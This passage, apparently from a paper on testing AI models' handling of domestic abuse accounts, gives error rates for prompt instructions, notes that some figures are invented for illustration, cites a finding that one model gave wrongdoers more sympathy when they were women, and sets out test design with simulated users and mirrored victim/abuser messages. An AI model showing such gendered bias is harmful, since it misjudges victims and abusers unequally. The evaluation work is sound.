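| "Be sceptical of all claims" | 28% | 41% | 9% | 5% |

The average of the four error rates is between 19% and 21% in every row, so a single score would make the instructions look equivalent. An audit that counted only misses would make the reminder about men look good, because it halves misses among abused men, but the reminder also more than doubles endorsement of abusive men's claims. The high rate for women's false claims is also invented, but the risk is plausible. In GAMA-Bench, where narrators admit their bad behaviour, Si and colleagues found that Doubao devoted an average of 31% of its reply to sympathy for the wrongdoer when the wrongdoer was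 a woman and 14% when the wrongdoer was a man.

A developer could require new guidance to narrow the gaps between groups without raising either error rate in any group by more than a preset margin. The margin depends on the number of accounts tested, because a measured rate of 20% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way with 100 accounts and by about 4 with 400.

Because the draft rules rely on questions, the test needs whole conversations. A person or another model can play the user, working from a sheet that lists the facts and what the user will hide. As far as the text allows, scorers shouldn't know which group a case belongs to. The false claims should come from every group in the test, including disabled people and partner-carers. Martin and Panteloudakis point out that victims of a disabled abuser may struggle to be believed.

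Some messages should appear word for word in both sets, with a history that makes the writer the victim in one and the abuser in the other. No model can tell the two cases apart at first, so the same opening reply has to suit both. It must name the behaviour and offer safety information in case the writer is the victim, but it must not condemn the partner or help find them in case the writer is the abuser. After that, the model's replies should differ between the two cases only once the writer's answers differ.
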